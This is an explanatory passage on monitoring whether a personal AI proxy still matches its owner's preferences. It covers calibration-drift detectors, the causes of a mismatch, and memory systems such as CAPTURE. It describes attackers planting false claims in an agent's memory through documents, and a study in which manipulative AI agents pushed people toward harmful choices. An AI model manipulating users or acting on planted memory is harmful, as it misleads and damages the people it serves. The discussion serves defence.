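Farran's PITMonitor detects any change in calibration, even if the model was badly calibrated to begin with. It works on numerical forecasts, such as what price someone would accept. For each outcome, it records the probability that the forecast gave to a lower value. It then ranks each new probability among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the monitor bets on ranks that have come up too often.

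PITMonitor also places a small new stake at every step, in case the change starts there. With eₜ as the latest factor, the total is

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1)))

The stakes add up to no more than 1, so an alarm that goes off when the bets' combined value reaches 20 still has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. But later stakes are tiny, so a bet that begins at the hundredth answer has to grow about 202,000-fold to set off the alarm on its own.

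Farran compared PITMonitor with seven older detectors on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 samples before the drift and 2,500 after. ADWIN keeps a window of recent data and drops the older part when its average differs too much from the newer part's.

| Average delay in samples | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change everywhere | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual change everywhere | 189 | 27 |
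| Change that starts in part of the data and spreads | 1,919 | 115 |
| Streams with a false alarm | 3.8% | 0.9% |

ADWIN was faster and had fewer false alarms. Farran objects that its guarantee covers a single window, not the whole stream, so false alarms can accumulate. This matters less for a proxy, because 2,500 answers at three a week would take 16 years. More seriously, detectors like ADWIN usually measure the size or number of errors, so they would miss a proxy that became overconfident without making more mistakes.

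The delay under local drift is a problem for proxies, because their drift is often local. If she changes jobs, her answers about work events may change while her answers about family don't. At her rate, 1,919 answers would take 12 years. Her delay could be very different, because it depends on the size of the drift and because the benchmark used numerical data instead of yes-or-no matches. Farran also notes that a long stable period makes a later change harder to detect, and that an improvement in calibration can set off the alarm.

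After an alarm, PITMonitor uses a Bayesian calculation to estimate when the change began. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 samples for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual one, but 1,839 for the spreading one. For a proxy, the estimated start date would show which sent messages need checking.

Several other detectors failed because of their settings. With its default settings, Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised a false alarm on 99.6% of Farran's streams. In *Who Drifted*, a Page–Hinkley detector tuned on data without drift kept false alarms down but missed a subtle change, while the betting test caught 83% to 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and the kind of drift. Such tuning requires a long record without drift, which a new user of a proxy can't supply.

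### Evidence that rises and then falls

Calibration can fail for a while and recover, so the result of a check can depend on when someone makes it. Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations over about five years. For wind speed in Schwerin, the evidence against calibration passed 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell to almost zero. The forecasts had been biased throughout, but the bias changed direction, so bets based on the earlier pattern began to lose. A single test at the end, covering the whole period, would have found little wrong.

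In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) found similar episodes in forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Some of their models were overconfident mainly during the financial crisis or the surge in prices after the pandemic. A proxy might likewise fail during a divorce or a busy season at work and then recover. The software should therefore record the alarm when the product first reaches 20 and keep it even if the product falls again. A low product doesn't prove the proxy is well calibrated, because the bet may have been on the wrong kind of error.

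Multiplying all the factors can overstate the evidence when the person's answers arrive late. If the proxy replies to four invitations to the same conference before she answers any of them, one misunderstanding can produce four disagreements. Grob and colleagues use a method from Arnold and colleagues that puts such decisions into separate products, averages the highest value each product has reached, and divides the average by a penalty. When answers arrive four decisions late, the penalty is about 3.8, so the average has to reach about 75 instead of 20.

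### Pooling answers after an update

A company with 1,000 users who each answer three audit questions a week gets 3,000 answers a week. If an update lowers every proxy's agreement with its user from 85% to 75%, the 89 answers needed for an alarm arrive within about five hours.

Pooling works less well if the update affects only some people. Suppose agreement falls to 65% for one user in ten and stays at 85% for the rest. The average is then 83%, and a bet on 75% will usually lose money. A bet on 83% would succeed after about 2,000 answers, or five days, but it wouldn't show which users were affected. The woman in Lisbon would need about 31 answers of her own, or ten weeks, to find out whether she was one of them.

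The company can also compare the two versions of the model without asking any users. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a betting test for whether two versions behave differently by more than a chosen tolerance. The company could run such a test on stored decisions before it releases the update. The test could show that the proxy's choices have changed, but not whether the new ones are further from hers.

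Testing each user separately produces many false alarms. With 10,000 users and a 5% limit on each one's chance of a false alarm, up to 500 unchanged proxies could trigger alarms. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. In one method, strong evidence of change in several streams (here, users) lowers the level of evidence required from each. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that controlling the false discovery rate can cause long delays when a change comes late, because the required level of evidence may have risen by then.

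### Testing each type of decision

She might want separate tests for invitations, purchases, messages and two other types of decision. With each alarm set at 20, the five tests together could have up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. Setting each alarm at 100 keeps the total to at most 5%. If the audits are spread evenly over the five types, each type gets only about 31 answers a year.

| What has drifted | One test on all answers | Separate tests, alarm at 100 |
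|---|---|---|
| Everything, to 75% agreement | 30 weeks | more than 4 years for any one type |
| Purchases only, to 50% agreement | 68 weeks | 40 weeks |

Separate tests are faster only when the drift is concentrated. She can run the overall test alongside the separate ones by giving each kind half of the allowed false alarms, with the overall alarm set at 40 and the separate ones at 200. Detection then takes about 36 weeks for the general drift and about 46 for the drift in purchases, so covering both adds little delay.

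### Acting before the alarm

If the proxy makes 15 decisions a week by itself, a fall from 85% to 75% adds about 45 wrong answers in the 30 weeks before the alarm sounds. The software can make the proxy ask more often sooner, on weaker evidence, because a few needless questions do little harm. Ville's inequality also holds at lower thresholds. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5, and after a fall to 75% it gets there in about 16 weeks.

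The rule for asking shows how far to tighten. Keep the earlier costs (2 euros per interruption and one mistaken answer in fifty), and suppose again that one update in ten lowers agreement from 85% to 75%. As the evidence grows, the proxy should act alone only on cheaper decisions:

| Running product | Probability of a drop | Proxy's chance of being right | Act alone if a mistake costs less than |
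|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 84% | 14 euros |
| 5 | 36% | 81% | 12 euros |
| 20 | 69% | 78% | 10 euros |
| Certain drop | 100% | 75% | 9 euros |

The limit changes gradually, without a jump at 20. The alarm is more useful for steps that take a lot of work, such as retraining the proxy or reviewing the messages it has sent.

The software can also ask more audit questions when there is evidence of drift. The guarantee still holds if the software bases the number of questions on the product so far. If it goes from three questions a week to nine when the product reaches 3, the expected time to the alarm falls from 30 weeks to about 17. The audits should still cover the choices the proxy would have made alone under the old threshold. Otherwise agreement could rise because the proxy now passes the harder decisions to her.

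## Which has changed, the person or the model?

An alarm can show that a proxy no longer matches the person, but not why. Suppose the proxy in Lisbon has accepted several dinner invitations this month that its owner would have declined. The mismatch could come from her, from the base model (the general language model the proxy runs on), or from the proxy's memory (the notes it keeps about her between conversations).

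| Cause | Example | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change of preference | She has a baby and no longer goes out in the evening | She answers old questions differently, and still does months later |
| Temporary context | She has a deadline this month | Her old answers return when the deadline has passed |
| Outdated memory | She wrote in March that she had given up work dinners, but the memory still lists her as keen | Her own messages already record the change |
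| Memory applied where it doesn't belong | The proxy noted that she likes meeting strangers on holiday, and uses this for sales dinners | The note is true, but the proxy answers correctly without it |
| Replaced base model | The company updated the model | The old model still answers correctly with the same memory |
| False information in memory | The proxy copied a claim about her from a document that someone else wrote | The proxy answers correctly without the note, and she says it was never true |

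The right repair for one cause of drift can do harm when the cause is different. If the person really has stopped going out, the proxy should update its memory. But if an attacker planted that claim, updating the memory does what the attacker wanted.

### Re-running old questions

Suppose she and the proxy agreed on 20 of 25 questions in January, but agree on only 14 of the same questions in June. If the software kept the January model and a copy of the January memory, it can combine each model with each memory and compare all the answers with those she gave in January. With invented figures, the three simplest patterns look like this:

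| Matches with her January answers | She changed | The model is the cause | The memory is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January model, January memory | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| June model, January memory | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| January model, June memory | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| June model, June memory | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Her own answers in June | 14 | 20 | 20 |

The last row is the reason for asking her again. If she normally repeats 80% of her answers, she would repeat 14 or fewer out of 25 less than 1% of the time by chance, so 14 is good evidence that she has changed. She would repeat 17 or fewer about 11% of the time, so 17 is much weaker evidence.

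Real results will be harder to interpret, because several causes can act at once and a model may answer the same question differently on two runs. The software should therefore run each version several times. If the company has withdrawn the January model, the software can still fill in the first row from the log, but not the third.

Repeating the question right away won't show whether her change is lasting or temporary. The software has to ask again later, or ask now whether she would accept the same dinner in a month, without a deadline. It should ask her to choose rather than to explain. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, although urgency didn't predict which emails they wanted help with. She might similarly blame her workload for a refusal that depended on who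 else was coming.

### When the company replaces the base model

Many agents keep everything about their user outside the model, in memory and instructions, which suggests that a new model could take over without any visible change. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) says that no earlier work had tested this by keeping the stored material fixed, replacing the model, and measuring whether the agent still followed that material. This test compares the first two rows of the table.

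*Heirloom* (2026) measured how moving a phone's personalised model to a new base model affects individual users. The task was to tag films as each user would. The method trains the new model on the old personalised model's answers to inputs stored on the phone, and needs no fresh answers from the user. In one upgrade, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, average accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points from 54.3%. Fifteen of 19 users gained and three lost, though some of these small changes may be due to chance. Across three upgrades, accuracy was generally 1.5 to 3.1 points lower with public or model-written inputs than with the stored ones, which is a reason to keep the person's old inputs.

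A new model may also have trouble with notes that an older one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old memory and finding out where information was lost before choosing a repair. For a dinner that the proxy got wrong, the software could make three checks:

- Writing: does the memory contain the relevant fact at all?
- Retrieval: did the proxy's search of the memory return it?
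- Reading: does the proxy answer correctly when the fact is placed directly in its prompt?

If the proxy never recorded the fact, the software has to go back to her original messages. The paper therefore also advises keeping a protected copy of the source history when policy allows.

### True notes in the wrong place

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a person's private habits affect unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, an agent has a note that the user likes to skim novels. When it has to merge a large product catalogue, it may choose a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one. The benchmark has 105 such scenarios, with notes that suggest impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk or a liking for independence.

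The researchers ran each scenario with no notes, with neutral notes and with the suggestive notes, then measured the share of critical settings for which the model chose a worse value than it had without notes. That share was 38% to 83% with suggestive notes, depending on the model, and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. All eight models showed the effect, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised each scenario to produce as much drift as possible. The notes also sometimes shared words, such as "quick", with the settings. When they gave each scenario notes written for a different one, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. They don't estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

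A proxy's software can use the same comparison to diagnose an error. If the proxy wrongly accepts the sales dinner with its real notes but declines it with neutral notes and with none, something in the real notes caused the error. Removing the notes one at a time can then identify which one. If the proxy accepts the dinner even without notes, the memory isn't the only problem.

Preventing the error is harder than finding it. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced its share of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its 0.07 with neutral notes. A filter that removed irrelevant notes beforehand worked perfectly on the benchmark, where private and professional matters never overlap, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant notes and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Three widely used memory programs also tended to drop the context when they stored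 a preference, so a remark about novels could become a general rule.

A note about style can affect decisions too. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave models 20 questions in which a user faced a choice. With neutral notes, the models recommended an option without setting out the trade-offs in at most 3% of answers. With a note that the user preferred short answers, they did so in 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model. The user saw only a short recommendation and couldn't tell that the note had caused it.

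Sometimes the choice stays the same while the reasons change. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models open questions about topics such as workplace disputes, and labelled each step of the models' written reasoning with the value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or respecting feelings. In every model, adding an irrelevant fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability, changed the sequence of values significantly more than adding meaningless filler did. The final answers often remained plausible, though people rated them less helpful. A monthly comparison of choices would miss this change, which matters if the woman in Lisbon relies on the proxy's stated reasons to check its suggestions.

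### Has the preference changed?

A proxy can have a perfect record of what someone said and still be wrong about what they want now. HorizonBench, a test by Li and colleagues, distinguishes failures to retain information from failures to update it, using 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Over six months of conversations, each user mentions a life event without stating the preference that it changed. When a preference has changed, the possible answers always include the old one. A model that picks the old preference has probably retained what the user said but failed to update it, while a model that picks another wrong answer has more likely lost or misunderstood the information.

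The same distinction helps explain the proxy's wrong answers about dinners. If they all fit what she wanted last year, its memory is probably outdated. If they fit nothing she has ever said, the base model or a false note is a more likely cause.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that run errands for people whose preferences change. Its 56 invented users have more than 2,000 preferences between them, some of which appear, disappear or shift from one task to the next. The agent has to infer these preferences from conversations and from records of browsing and orders, much of which is irrelevant, and then order deliveries, arrange visits to local businesses or book travel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the models tested without extended reasoning, completed 45.6% of tasks on average and 26.7% on all four attempts when it could read the full history. When it had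 to rely on its own notes, these figures fell to 42.7% and 20.7%. The scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many failures came from missing a change of preference.

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, ask why a user's view changed. Their 2,400 scripted histories each cover 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. In some conversations the user changes their mind because of new evidence. In others there is no new evidence, but the conversation gives the model an opportunity to nudge the user. After each one, the model estimates what the user now believes. Three of the seven models, all from 2024, did as follows when they could retrieve earlier conversations:

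| Model | Tracking changes based on evidence | Resisting drift | Sensitivity to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The last column is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the share of conversations without new evidence in which it did so. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that are good at following real changes are bad at resisting drift. The three models above fit that conclusion, but the other four did worse than Gemini and Claude on both measures. Apart from GPT-4o, models that did better on one measure usually did better on the other.

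The score for resisting drift also looks doubtful. The published formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual view. If the user's view doesn't change, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score, however far its estimate moved. The last column doesn't have this problem. Because scripted users can't be persuaded, none of the scores show that a model changed anyone's mind.

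### The change signal in preference-aware memory update

A proxy could look for changes by comparing recent behaviour with older behaviour. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, keep two averages of each preference. The short one, S, covers only the last few observations. The long one, E, moves a little towards each new observation p:

new E = β × old E + (1 − β) × p

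The change signal is the difference between them, scaled by how much they normally vary:

C = |S − E| / √(Var(S) + Var(E))

The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When C exceeds a threshold, the system can rewrite its instructions or reorganise its memory.

Suppose the woman in Lisbon has been accepting 80% of dinners and then declines every one. With S averaged over five dinners and β = 0.9, the first five refusals bring S to 0 and E to 0.47, a gap of 0.47. After 20 refusals, E has dropped to 0.10, so the gap is only 0.10 even though she is still declining. The gap therefore marks the start of a change and then fades. A busy fortnight would also produce the same gap as the first weeks of a lasting change, so the proxy still has to find out which it is.

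Sun and colleagues apply the method to five features of style: tone, length, emotion, density of information and formality. They measure length and density from the assistant's replies. If a new base model writes longer replies, the signal could wrongly indicate that the user's taste has changed. A proxy should compute such measures from choices the person made without its help.

The evidence for the signal is limited. Removing it lowered scores on questions about when events happened, for example from 22.35 to 16.24 with one memory system. But those scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. The direct test of whether the signal detects a change used a single invented conversation of five turns.

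### CAPTURE

A real change of mind and a planted claim can look identical when an agent first reads them. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an agent whose user has always wanted detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, the agent reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in team meetings, or may be making a sarcastic remark about a long answer. Someone else may also have put the sentence into a document the agent read.

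CAPTURE, their memory system, handles such statements in three steps:

1. A small language model extracts the claim, its scope, how long it is meant to last and where it came from. About seven in ten messages contain no preference, so the model also learns to skip messages.
2. A second model, the gate, compares the claim with the user's history and assigns a probability to each of six updates: keep the old note, add a new one, narrow the old one to a certain context, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user.
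3. The system asks if the probabilities are spread too evenly. It measures the spread by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one update is certain and 1.79 when all six are equally likely. The threshold is 1.24.

Taken literally, this threshold is quite high. If the gate is evenly split between revising a note and quarantining the claim, the entropy is only 0.69, so the system wouldn't ask. Entropy also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, so a proxy would do better to use the gate's probabilities in the rule for asking.

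Each note goes into one of three layers, which fade at different rates. Confidence in a note is multiplied by exp(−γt), where t is the number of days since the user last confirmed the note, and a learned factor adjusts the result.

| Kind of note | Example | γ per day | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | She doesn't drink alcohol | 0.01 | 87% |
| Contextual | She keeps replies to her project team short | 0.1 | 25% |
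| Temporary | She wants a quiet week | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| In quarantine | She has supposedly given up dinners | 0.135 | 15%, then removed |

Overwriting a stable note takes two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session. A quarantined claim has no effect on replies unless later evidence supports it. The rates at which notes fade suit daily conversations with an assistant better than rare decisions. If invitations to conference panels come every two months, a contextual note about panels would fade to 0.2% of its original confidence between invitations.

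### Why recency and source are not enough

Simpler systems judge a new claim by how long ago the user last confirmed the old note, or by the channel through which the claim arrived. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two facts. Suppose that genuine changes and planted claims arrive as follows, in invented figures:

| What the rule can observe | Genuine changes | Planted claims |
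|---|---|---|
| From her, old note recently confirmed | 30% | 10% |
| From her, old note not recently confirmed | 40% | 20% |
| From a document, old note recently confirmed | 10% | 30% |
| From a document, old note not recently confirmed | 20% | 40% |

Planted claims can appear to come from her when she passes on text that someone else wrote. A rule that accepts everything from her and nothing from documents rejects 30% of genuine changes and accepts 30% of planted claims.

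No rule based on these facts can do better. A rule that accepts nothing has error rates that add up to 100%, since it rejects every genuine change. Accepting a row subtracts that row's share of genuine changes and adds its share of planted claims. This lowers the sum by 20 points for each of the first two rows and raises it by 20 points for each of the others. In general,

planted claims accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

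where δ is the sum of the differences in the rows where genuine changes are more common, here 0.40. If an attacker can make planted claims arrive at the same times and through the same channels as genuine ones, δ is 0, and the best rule is no better than guessing.

Hossain and colleagues estimated δ at 0.335 on 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted changes. A rule of trusting only the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. These two error rates sum to 66.5%, which is exactly the limit.

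Hossain and colleagues also prove that using the whole history never makes the best rule worse against a given attacker. The history helps when two claims have similar timing and sources but differ in another way, such as whether the user has switched between the same two preferences before. Asking the user can work even better because it adds new information. They caution that their proof about asking partly assumes its conclusion, since their definition of a genuine change includes changes that the user later confirms.

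### How well CAPTURE works

The main test used simulated conversations with 96 users, on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints counted as false changes. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the personalised replies to the same model's replies without personalisation.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded | False changes stored | Win rate |
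|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 61.5% |
| Same training labels, simpler memory | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% | 69.3% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 71.5% |

Most of CAPTURE's lead over the simple rules comes from its training examples, which showed the correct update for each situation. The simpler system, given the same examples, had a win rate 2.2 points below CAPTURE's (95% interval 0.6 to 3.9). The layers and the continuous fading account for the rest of the lead.

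When a user had different preferences in two settings, CAPTURE narrowed a note in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a system that replaced old notes with new ones. CAPTURE asked the user a question on 7.8% of turns. About 79% of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases where it should have.

An attacker who knew how CAPTURE worked raised the success rate of planted claims from 11.5% to 24.7%. The rule that trusted only the user's channel let through 22.1% under similar conditions, and the gap between 24.7% and 22.1% could be due to chance. CAPTURE's remaining advantage over that rule was that it followed more genuine changes.

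The researchers also recruited 40 people, who talked to an assistant without personalisation in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, the participants marked every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, limited to a context, or wrong. The researchers then froze the conversations, added six planted claims per person, and replayed them to each memory system. CAPTURE's win rate was 4.5 points higher than that of the system that replaced old notes. In the simulation, the gap was 5.4 points. Participants also gave CAPTURE's replies a higher average rating, 4.1 against 3.8.

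This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but nobody in the study used CAPTURE. During the replay, the participant's stored label supplied a perfect answer to each of CAPTURE's questions. The participants also marked only what the software had found, so preferences it had missed didn't count against it. Three weeks is too short to test the stable layer, because a note there keeps 81% of its confidence over that time.

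Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench, without further training and without letting it ask questions. Favouring recent statements scored slightly higher on revising beliefs (0.79 against 0.78), but CAPTURE scored higher on resolving contradictions (0.72 against 0.58). Trusting the latest statement is often reasonable where nobody plants false claims.

### When the person moves towards the proxy

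A proxy and a person can also come to agree more because the person has changed to match the proxy. If the woman in Lisbon reads the proxy's suggestions every day, she may start to choose as it does. Agreement would then rise even though the proxy had become no better at predicting what she would have wanted without it.

Conversations with AI can shift people's stated preferences. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI agent. After talking to agents designed to manipulate them, they rated the best option lower and a harmful one higher. They still rated the manipulative agents about as favourably as the others, so asking people whether they trust an agent may not reveal its influence. The study doesn't show how strongly an ordinary proxy, which has no instruction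 to manipulate its owner, would affect her.

People may also come to like an option because they believe they chose it. *Aligning to Illusions* used pairs of texts to test choice blindness, in which people don't notice that the option they believe they chose is one they rejected. A proxy's owner might see an acceptance in her sent mail, take it for her own decision, and act consistently with it afterwards. The software would then store a preference that began as the proxy's mistake.

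Such effects are hard to measure even without AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research on how choosing changes preferences, going back to a 1956 experiment by Brehm. It also cites a critical review of the usual method. For example, suppose she gives two restaurants the same rating, chooses the first, and later rates it higher. Choosing it may have raised her opinion of it, or her first ratings may have been imprecise and the choice only revealed which restaurant she had preferred all along.

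A frozen copy of the proxy can help detect whether the person has changed. Suppose the proxy agreed with her on 18 of 25 questions in January and 21 in June. The proxy may have learned more about her in that time, but a copy frozen in January has not. If the frozen copy also agrees with her more often in June, her answers have moved towards the copy's.

Her ordinary inconsistency will also shift some answers, but about as many away from the copy's choices as towards them. If five answers have moved towards the copy and two away, inconsistency alone would produce a split at least that uneven in the copy's favour 23% of the time. If 20 have moved towards it and eight away, inconsistency alone would do so about 2% of the time.

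This still doesn't prove that the proxy caused the change. Proxies tend to give typical answers, and a new job might make hers more typical. To check, the software could hide the proxy's suggestions on a randomly chosen half of topics for several months. If her answers move towards the frozen copy mainly on the topics where she saw suggestions, the suggestions are probably responsible. Answering blind alone stops her from copying the current guess, but she could still repeat habits she picked up from earlier ones.

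Influence isn't always harmful. The proxy may have changed her mind by pointing out that late dinners leave her tired for morning meetings. The software can show her the January and June answers side by side, without saying which the proxy favours, and ask which she would keep. Her reply is closer to her considered choice than either answer alone.

### Matching the response to the cause

While the cause is unknown, the proxy should usually ask. If there is a 70% chance that she really has given up dinners, declining one where a mistake costs 40 euros has an expected loss of 12 euros, compared with the 2.80 calculated earlier for asking. Her answer may also help to identify the cause. Once the cause is clear, the repairs differ:

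| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| Lasting change of preference | Update the note, and keep the old version with its dates |
| Temporary context | Narrow the change to that context, with an end date |
| Outdated memory | Update the note from her original messages |
| Memory applied where it doesn't belong | Narrow the note to the context it came from |
| Replaced base model | Roll back to the old model, or ask more often until the new one passes the stored questions |
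| False information in memory | Suspend the decisions it could affect, and roll back the memory |
| She has moved towards the proxy | Ask her without showing a suggestion, and don't treat her earlier approvals as evidence of her preferences |

Suspension can be limited to the kinds of decisions the false note affects. If the note is about dinners, the proxy can keep declining sales webinars while its owner reviews the dinner invitations it has answered since the note appeared. If the note is about whom the proxy may pay, the proxy should stop all payments until she has checked the note.

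Rolling back the memory also removes everything the proxy has correctly learned since that date. If the false note was added in April and nobody found it until June, going back to the March copy would erase the news that she has a baby. The software should therefore list the notes added since March, with their sources, and restore the ones she confirms.
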